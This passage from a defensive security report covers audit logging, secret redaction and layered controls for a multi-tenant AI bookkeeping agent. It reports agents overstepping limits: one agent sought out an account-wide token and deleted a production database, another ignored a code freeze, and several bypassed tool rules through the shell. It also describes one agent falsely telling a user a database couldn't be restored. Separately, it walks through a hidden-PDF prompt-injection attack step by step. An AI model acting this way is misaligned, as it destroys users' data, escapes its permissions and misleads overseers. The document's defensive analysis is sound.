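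The log needs the same tenant check as the documents. Agent Assembly labels each record with its tenant and agent when it sends the record for storage. If the organisation's identifier is missing, the label falls back to the team's identifier and then to a shared "default", which could mix two customers' records. It would be safer to hold back a record with no tenant and alert an engineer.

Within Alder, the finance manager may need refund records but not the payroll agent's records. The service's engineers usually need times and error codes without customer text. Each decryption should create its own log entry. The bookkeeping agent should have no access to the log by default, because searching the log would put old text back into the model's input, where it could spread again.

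### Substitutes for an agent that has to keep working

The agent has to act on details that the log's filter removes, so applying the same filter to the agent's input to keep secrets from the model provider can cause mistakes. If the host replaced every customer's name with "REDACTED", the agent couldn't tell Holt Joinery from Dean Interiors and might refund the wrong one.

Xia and Park measured this problem. Their program, SlotGuard, runs on the user's side and rewrites the transcript before it goes to the provider:

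1. It finds private values with rules, and optionally with a small local model.
2. It replaces private parts of file paths with labels but keeps the useful structure. `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` becomes `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`, which is still recognisably a PDF in a legal folder.
3. It replaces each credential with a fake one in the same format, and uses the same fake every time.
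4. When the model requests a tool call, SlotGuard checks the substitutes and restores the real values locally.

Four models received 200 tasks with different versions of the transcript. Each typed placeholder in the table shows the kind of value it replaces and a code that stays the same wherever that value appears.

| Model | Original text | Generic redaction | Typed placeholders | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
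| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

Generic redaction made the agents almost useless. Typed placeholders were less damaging, but they leaked 23.5% of 852 planted credentials. They missed all 200 credentials that appeared in separate pieces, because no single piece looked like a secret. SlotGuard, which links related pieces across the conversation, leaked none.

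Xia and Park used synthetic tasks with planted secrets and did not test whether an attacker could reconstruct hidden values from the surrounding text. A fake key in the right format also reveals what kind of key it replaced. The large gap between crude redaction and consistent substitutes is still convincing because it appeared with all four models.

An audit log should replace each secret with a plain label such as "payment key removed". Nobody has to run a command from the log, so the label doesn't need to look like a real key. A realistic fake key could lead an investigator to try to cancel a credential that never existed.

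### One refund record, rewritten

Suppose the host had logged the Holt Joinery refund like this:

```
record     20418
message    "Holt Joinery was billed twice. Bank login is
           alder-office, oak-table-71, if you need to check."
call       /refunds?token=EXAMPLE-90&invoice=A-3318&amount=480
card       400000******1234, hash 5e1c...
reply      paid, PS-88120, request had token=EXAMPLE-90
```

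The bank password is in the clerk's message, and the access token appears in both the web address and the reply. An attacker could recover the card number from its hash. Yet the record doesn't even identify the clerk or the approver. A safe version contains more useful information:

```
record         20418
written        3 Dec 2026, 14:32:09.412 UTC, by refund-gateway
tenant         Alder
asked by       clerk-12
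message        conversation 7f3a, message 1, encrypted, key M-881
removed        1 password from message 1, before storage
agents         bookkeeping-agent, version 3.4
permission     G-551: refund Holt Joinery, max £480, one use
policy         refunds, version 12, rule 3
credential     token T-90 (identifier only)
action         issue_refund, invoice A-3318, £480.00
paid to        card token C-2207
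digest         9b41...
approved by    finance-manager-2, 14:31:52, digest 9b41...
decision       allowed, see record 20416
result         paid, payment service reference PS-88120
previous hash  c27e...
```

An investigator can find out who asked for the refund, who approved it, which rule allowed it and whether the money moved. If somebody steals T-90, a search for that name finds every action that used it. If Holt Joinery says the money went to the wrong card, the investigator can compare C-2207 with the token on the original payment. The investigator needs key M-881 to read the clerk's exact words, but the key doesn't reveal the password.

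Alder can also see from the "removed" line that it has a password to change. The filter kept the password out of the log, but the clerk had already sent it to the bookkeeping service and probably to the model's provider.

### Filtering before storage

The filter has to run before the host writes the record. If a nightly job cleaned the log instead, a backup might already contain the password, and editing the record would break the hash chain. Agent Assembly scans for credentials before it forwards a record and again just before it stores one, in case the program that forwarded it is faulty or out of date. If the filter crashes, the host should write the listed fields and leave out the free text, so that the log loses some detail but doesn't expose secrets.

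The host may send the same message to a performance trace, a debugging file, a saved conversation and a crash report, and those copies need the same treatment. Grafana's filter cleans traces before they leave the application, but developers have to switch it on, and by default it doesn't filter users' messages, so it would let the clerk's bank password through. One passage in the documentation describes a scan of the model's text, while another lists model responses as uncovered, so developers should test whether the filter catches secrets there.

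Deleting a copy of a secret may not remove it. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) planted 35 secrets in conversations that an agent turned into memories, then deleted those conversations in the ordinary way. All 35 secrets were still in the database file, in space the database had marked as free but not overwritten. It also found 26 of them through embeddings that the search index had hidden but not deleted. An agent may also have summarised a secret in a later note, so the service has to record which notes came from which messages.

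### Planted test secrets

The service can test all this with fake credentials, much as it tests tenant isolation with marker records:

1. Create a different fake for each type of credential and each of the six routes, so that any leak identifies its source.
2. Vary the surroundings. Put a comma or an "&" after some fakes, end some with a hyphen, encode some, and split some across two messages.
3. Send them through the system and confirm that each one reached the agent or tool.
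4. Search the stored files themselves, including traces, backups and space marked as free. A search through the log's own screen would miss deleted text.
5. Repeat the test after every change to the filter or the agent.

The test can miss faulty rules. In Mishra's first attempt, the text around each credential included the word `SECRET`, which triggered a general rule. Every credential therefore appeared to be detected, and the faults in the specific rules didn't show until Mishra switched to neutral names.

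Testing with more types of fake credentials is also more useful than testing with more fakes of the same type. In Mishra's comparison of three scanners, each scanner found either all 40 samples of a credential type or none. Testing with 300 fakes of one type therefore reveals little more than testing with one, but using ten types in ten settings could expose many separate faults.

### When somebody finds a secret in the log

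Suppose the filter misses `oak-table-71`, and an engineer finds it in the clerk's stored message three months later. The order of the response matters:

1. **Replace the credential.** Alder changes the bank password. Erasing the log can't help if somebody has already copied it. Chen and colleagues found that after developers removed credentials from 107 skills, the same credentials survived in more than 50 independent copies of the code.
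2. **Look for misuse.** Alder checks the bank's own records for logins it can't explain, from the day the clerk sent the message.
3. **Find the copies.** The engineer searches by fingerprint where possible, because typing the password into a search box could put it in the search tool's log.
4. **Destroy the content's key.** The service deletes M-881, and every encrypted copy of the message becomes unreadable, including those in backups.
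5. **Record the erasure.** A new entry states who erased the message in record 20418, when and why.

The chain still verifies after step 4 if each hash covers a commitment to the message instead of the message itself:

***c*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ ‖ messageᵢ)**

***h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ listed fieldsᵢ ‖ *c*ᵢ)**

Here *r*ᵢ is a random 128-bit value that the host encrypts together with the message. The record keeps *c*ᵢ after the erasure, so an auditor can recompute every hash without the message. Destroying the key also makes *r*ᵢ unreadable, so nobody can test guesses at the message against *c*ᵢ.

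Some designs omit *r*ᵢ. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway whose chain covers a plain digest of each message, and Bindschaedler and colleagues also keep a plain hash of the encrypted content in each record. Both chains remain intact after erasure, but someone could confirm a guess at a short or predictable message. The European Union's data protection authorities have a similar concern about blockchains, which also cannot be edited. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain*, their guidelines still treat a hash of personal data as personal data, and generally treat hashes without a key or random value as inadequate.

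The service also has to destroy the right key. Kodathala's gateway erases a message by clearing the encrypted text from the live database, but a backup from the previous day would still have that text, and the gateway's master key could still decrypt it. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, anyone with the batch key can derive a deleted record key again, and anyone with the master secret can derive a deleted batch key again. Only destroying the master secret would work, but that would make every record that depends on it unreadable. Using a separate random key for each message avoids these problems but requires a large table of keys.

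Keys in that table also need careful deletion. If M-881 is in an ordinary database, deleting its row may leave the key in free space, just as the planted secrets remained in *Forget the Lineage*. Old backups of the table would also contain the key, so the service should keep them only briefly. In its revised guide to erasing storage media, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, added guidance on destroying keys and on keys that an outside company manages.

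None of this helps if the password is in an unencrypted field that the chain covers, such as "reason for refund". The service can leave the old password in place, which may be acceptable once Alder has changed it everywhere it was used. Or it can remove the field, start a new chain, and have Alder's accountants sign a statement explaining the break. Only the second option works for a customer's medical details, because nobody can replace them. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a draft for shared work between people and agents, therefore advises developers to keep unnecessary personal and confidential text out of permanent entries, and to store references or encrypted copies elsewhere.

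## How the four controls work together in real failures

An attacker needs to find only one harmful action that all four of the bookkeeping service's controls allow. Whether one exists depends on how the controls overlap, which is easiest to see by following one attack through all four.

### One attack, with every control in place

Suppose a supplier's PDF in Alder's files contains an instruction in white type for the agent to fetch Birch's March invoices and email them to an address that differs by one letter from Holt Joinery's.

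1. The clerk asks about the double billing, and `search_documents` returns the PDF among other letters. The tenant filter allows this because the PDF belongs to Alder. The model reads the hidden line and follows it.
2. The model searches for Birch's invoices. The host adds the condition "tenant is Alder", so none of Birch's documents come back.
3. The model guesses an invoice number, B-2071, and proposes `read_invoice`. The invoice store refuses because the clerk has no right to that invoice. The task's grant covers only Holt Joinery's invoices, so it excludes B-2071 too.
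4. The model tries to email the two Holt Joinery invoices it has already read. The grant allows one email to the address on file, and the host refuses the lookalike address.
5. The model asks for permission to use the new address. The approval screen shows it beside the one on file, and the clerk declines.
6. The log now has two refusals and a declined request within a minute, which triggers an alert. An engineer finds the PDF in the list of retrieved documents, removes it, and checks which other sessions retrieved it.

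The controls worked even though the model followed the attacker's instruction throughout. Surapani and colleagues distinguish between checking who delegated the authority for an action and checking where the text that prompted it came from. Steps 2 to 4 checked only authority. A label on the address, like those CaMeL uses, would also have shown that the address came from a supplier's PDF.

### The same attack with one control missing

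| Control removed | What happens | What still protects the data |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant isolation | The search returns Birch's invoices, and the model may quote them to the clerk | The host still refuses the email, but Alder has already seen Birch's data |
| Least privilege | The agent can try to email any Alder document to any address | Birch's data stays out of reach, and Alder's depends on whoever approves emails |
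| Approval gate | The host still refuses the lookalike address | Nothing stops a wrong action that the grant allows, such as a £480 refund that Alder doesn't owe |
| Audit log | The same calls fail | The PDF stays in Alder's files, and the next search that returns it starts the attack again |

Tenant isolation prevents harm to Birch outright, because the model can't leak text it never receives. Least privilege prevents the actions it excludes and limits the damage from those it allows. An approval gate only delays an action unless the approver notices the problem. Anthropic's testers noticed 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw.

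An audit log shows harm only after it happens, which may be too late. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code destroyed a developer's files at that speed, about 466 a second. Nobody reading a log could have intervened in time, but software that pauses an agent after an unusual burst of deletions could have saved most of the files. A log is therefore more useful when software monitors it too.

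A patient attacker can adapt to the controls. If Alder writes to the supplier every week, the hidden line could ask the agent to mention one customer's balance in each message. The supplier's address is on file, each message discloses little, and a clerk who approves dozens of them may miss the extra sentence. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and named enforcement while the agent runs and limits on such accumulated effects as the two main unresolved gaps.

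### 290 reports of damaged and leaked files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of problems with coding agents working on people's own computers. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US vulnerability database. The study excludes duplicates and cases in which the user explicitly requested the destructive action. The reports comprise 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

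The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand. An agent then labelled all 290, and they reviewed its work.

| Where a failure arose | Reports | Main forms |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), prompt injection (21) |
| The host program | 218 | Guardrails that failed (147), policies too rigid for the task (130) |
| The user's review | 105 | Automatic approval switched on (80), prompts that didn't show the effect (31) |

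The counts overlap because one report can have several causes. In 77 reports, the agent could get around a rule on its built-in tools by using the shell. For example, if the host refused to let it read a file, it could print the file with a shell command. In 28 reports, the user's instruction had dropped out of the model's context during a long session, which a better model alone wouldn't fix. Some of the 31 uninformative prompts were short. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

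These figures don't measure how often agents cause harm, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. The sample may also overstate the host's share, since people use GitHub issues to report faults in a product. In 40% of the reports that said whether data was recovered, some or all of it was permanently lost.

Zhong and colleagues' remedy is YoloFS, a filesystem that sits between the agent and the user's real files:

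1. It holds every change in a staging area until the user accepts it.
2. After each command, it gives the agent a list of the files that changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if the list looks wrong.
3. Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS asks the user before a command opens a file that no rule covers. The user can turn the answer into a rule for that file, whatever command tries to open it next.

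One test of YoloFS used 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed ten and asked the user about the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it accepted the changes as normal, but they were still in the staging area, where a user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS cut the average number of prompts from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, and 99% of the tasks succeeded. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4 prompts and completed every task.

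The eight reversals are a gain because they needed no human attention. The other three depend on somebody reading the list of changes carefully, and the tests used a program in place of human users. The test projects were also small, with 10 to 41 lines of code, so a deleted file was easy to spot. For the bookkeeping service, staging would suit edits to Alder's ledger but not refunds or emails, which take effect outside any filesystem.

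### A production database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software runs car rental businesses. Both the customer and the hosting company, Railway, published accounts. PocketOS's founder is Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Railway's version comes from Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Together they give this sequence:

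1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing. It met a credential that didn't match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and searched the computer for a token that would let it do so.
3. It found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole account.
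4. It sent a single deletion request to Railway's programming interface, which ran it immediately. Railway's dashboard would have waited 48 hours.

The volume held the production database. Crane wrote that the deletion took nine seconds and that customers spent the next day without records of who was collecting which car.

The accounts disagree about the backups and the tokens. Crane, writing about 30 hours after the deletion, believed that the recent backups were gone too. Abdelwahab later reported that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, but that Railway had recovered the database with all its data. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all, whereas Abdelwahab lists more restricted kinds and concedes that the process of creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right about the tokens,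 because Railway's project tokens are limited to one project, and optionally to one environment such as staging, but Abdelwahab mentions no limit on the kind of operation. A project token for production might therefore still have allowed the deletion.

Crane also published the agent's "confession", in which the agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. That text is weak evidence of the cause because the model generated it afterwards, in reply to a question. It does show that the model had the rules as written instructions, and they didn't stop the request.

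| Control | What it would probably have changed |
|---|---|
| A token limited to managing domains | Railway would have refused the request |
| A credential broker | The agent would have found no usable token on the computer |
| An approval gate in Railway's interface | Somebody could have refused, if the screen had said "live customer database" instead of showing a volume's identifier |
| A 48-hour delay | PocketOS could have reversed the deletion the same day |
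| An audit log | PocketOS could have identified the token and the request sooner, but the deletion would still have happened |

The table omits tenant isolation because all the data belonged to PocketOS. The comparable boundary is between staging and production, and the account-wide token crossed it.

Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API. Its staff already knew about the gap. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April. An employee replied that the recovery window covered only deletions made through the dashboard. ChromaDB's old web addresses had the same kind of fault, in that one route lacked a protection that another had.

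In July 2025, a similar confusion had already led an agent on Replit, a coding platform, to delete a customer's production database. The customer, Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent to show all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025). Both limits were only instructions, with no technical control to enforce them. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit then began to separate development databases from production ones automatically. If that separation had already been in place, an agent working in development probably couldn't have deleted the production database.

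Newer models can still make this mistake. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), Antipov (2026) reports that in July an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one. Backups recovered only part of the data.

### Private data that left through permitted tools

A leak is harder to repair than a deletion because restoring a backup can't take back what an outsider has seen. *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* ("One malicious lead against the whole CRM") (Antipov, 2026) describes a vulnerability called SalesBleed in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent for working with customer records. An outsider could put an instruction in a lead, which is a record of a possible customer. When an employee later asked the agent to process the lead, the agent gave out customer data.

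Tenant isolation would not have helped, since the records belonged to the company whose employee was using the agent. Least privilege probably would have helped, because processing one lead requires only that lead and perhaps a few related records, and a grant limited to them would have left little to steal. A rule restricting where the agent could send data would have protected even those records.

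Leaks also happen without an attacker. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reports that coding agents put more than 13,000 screenshots in public repositories, including pictures of customer records and unreleased features. It is reasonable to let a coding agent upload images, so a check on the tool's name would have allowed the uploads. A rule that allowed uploads only to private repositories would probably have prevented most of the exposure. A text scanner would have missed a customer's name in a picture. An approver would have needed to see the picture and that the repository was public, because a file name shows neither.

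An agent can also expose data just by reading it. In *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, Udinmwen (2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine review. It read all of the computer's environment variables (settings that programs share) and exposed live passwords. It had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions. A tool that returned one named setting would have exposed far less, and an alert after the first session might have prevented the same reads in the other nine.

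### Where the controls conflict

Strengthening one control can weaken another. If tenant isolation failed at step 2 of the attack on Alder, the approval screen might show Birch's invoice as the email's attachment. The clerk would then read Birch's data even if they refused to send it. The host should therefore check the tenant again before displaying anything to an approver.

The log can also reveal one customer to another. Alder's investigators need to know that the agent tried to read an invoice outside its permissions, but a record reading "B-2071 belongs to Birch" would reveal that Birch uses the service. Alder's copy can give the reason as "no such invoice for this user", while the service keeps the full details in a log that only its own staff can read. Alder then can't fully investigate the attempt without the service's help.

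Narrow permissions protect data but produce more requests for approval, and people respond by switching protection off. Zhong and colleagues cite a Cursor user who disabled delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. They also found that repeated prompts to rerun a command outside its sandbox led users to turn the sandbox off. Slightly wider permissions may therefore protect more than narrow ones that people disable. For instance, Alder could let the agent read all of Holt Joinery's invoices without asking and require approval only for new recipients.

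Redaction can remove the facts an investigator needs. The volume in the PocketOS case had an identifier that began `3d2c42fb`, which a filter for random-looking strings could mistake for a key. If the filter removed it, the log would show that a token was used to delete something but not what was deleted. The filter should skip such identifiers, as it skips digests.

Recovery tools can also destroy evidence. Zhong and colleagues point out that some filesystems discard everything that happened after a snapshot when they return to it, including the record of what went wrong. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes. But delayed deletion and preserved history are unwelcome when the data is a leaked password or belongs to a client who has left. Alder would want a 48-hour delay before deletion for its ledger and immediate erasure for the clerk's bank password, so a service needs to offer both and put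 a stricter approval gate on immediate erasure.

### One wrong identity, four wrong decisions

Controls that look independent may all rely on the same fact. Suppose the login service mistakenly lists a new Alder clerk as an employee of Birch.

| Control | What it does with the wrong identity |
|---|---|
| Tenant isolation | Returns Birch's documents and withholds Alder's |
| Least privilege | Applies the permissions of a Birch clerk |
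| Approval gate | Sends the request to Birch's finance manager |
| Audit log | Records that a Birch employee read a Birch invoice |

Every check passes, and the log's hash chain is valid. Arceo and Narsing include a correct link between login and tenant among the assumptions behind their 0% leak rate. More checks of the same token would not help. The service needs a second source to check that link against, such as each client's own staff list, which it could compare with its login records every night. It should also show the client's name at the top of every screen, so that the clerk can see if it isn't her employer's. Birch's finance manager might also notice an unfamiliar name.

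Shared causes make a layered system much weaker than simple multiplication suggests. Let *a* and *b* be the chances that two controls fail separately, and *s* the chance of a fault that disables both:

**chance that both fail = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *a* × *b***

In a hypothetical system, two controls each fail in 1% of attacks. If their failures share no cause, both fail in 0.01% of attacks. A shared fault that disables both in 0.5% of attacks raises that rate to about 0.51%, or 51 times as high. An engineer may therefore gain more by removing a shared cause than by adding another control.

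If the same model writes the task's permissions, the description on the approval screen and the summary in the log, one hidden instruction could also distort all three. The host should build the screen and the log entry from the actual request. A single failure can also destroy backups along with the data they protect, as Crane found when the deletion appeared to remove both.

### Harm outside all four controls

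A wrong answer can cause harm even if the agent does nothing forbidden. The agent might tell the clerk that Alder billed Holt Joinery twice when Alder actually did the job twice, and she might apologise and offer a refund herself. Replit's agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore his database, but Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually. If he had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently. Permission checks don't cover what a model writes to its own user, so protection has to come from testing the model and checking important answers against the records.

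Users can still do harm within their own rights. A clerk who wants to give money to a friend can request a £29 refund, just under Alder's approval threshold, and the agent will have valid authority to issue it. Limits on daily totals and a second approver reduce the loss, and the log may reveal a pattern. A dishonest finance manager may be able to both request and approve payments.

Text sent to an outside model leaves the bookkeeping service's control. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports a test in which the security researcher HD Moore sent AI services about two million prompts between July and November, each containing a different fake secret. Any attempt to use a secret therefore identified the service that had leaked it. Moore found that three providers had been breached without knowing it, and that some resellers logged prompts. The bookkeeping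 service can send less text and choose its provider carefully, but its permission rules don't apply on the provider's servers.

The most serious case is an intruder who controls the server where the host runs. Arceo and Narsing's guarantees explicitly exclude a compromised server and a malicious insider with access to it. Such an intruder could skip the tenant filter, invent an approval and write a false record in the normal format. Hourly checkpoints would expose changes to older records, but not a new record that was false from the start.

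Some protection therefore has to run on other machines. A separate approval service can sign each approval with a key that the host never holds, and the payment service can refuse any refund that lacks that signature. The payment service can also set its own daily limit on Alder's refunds, which an intruder on the bookkeeping server could not raise.
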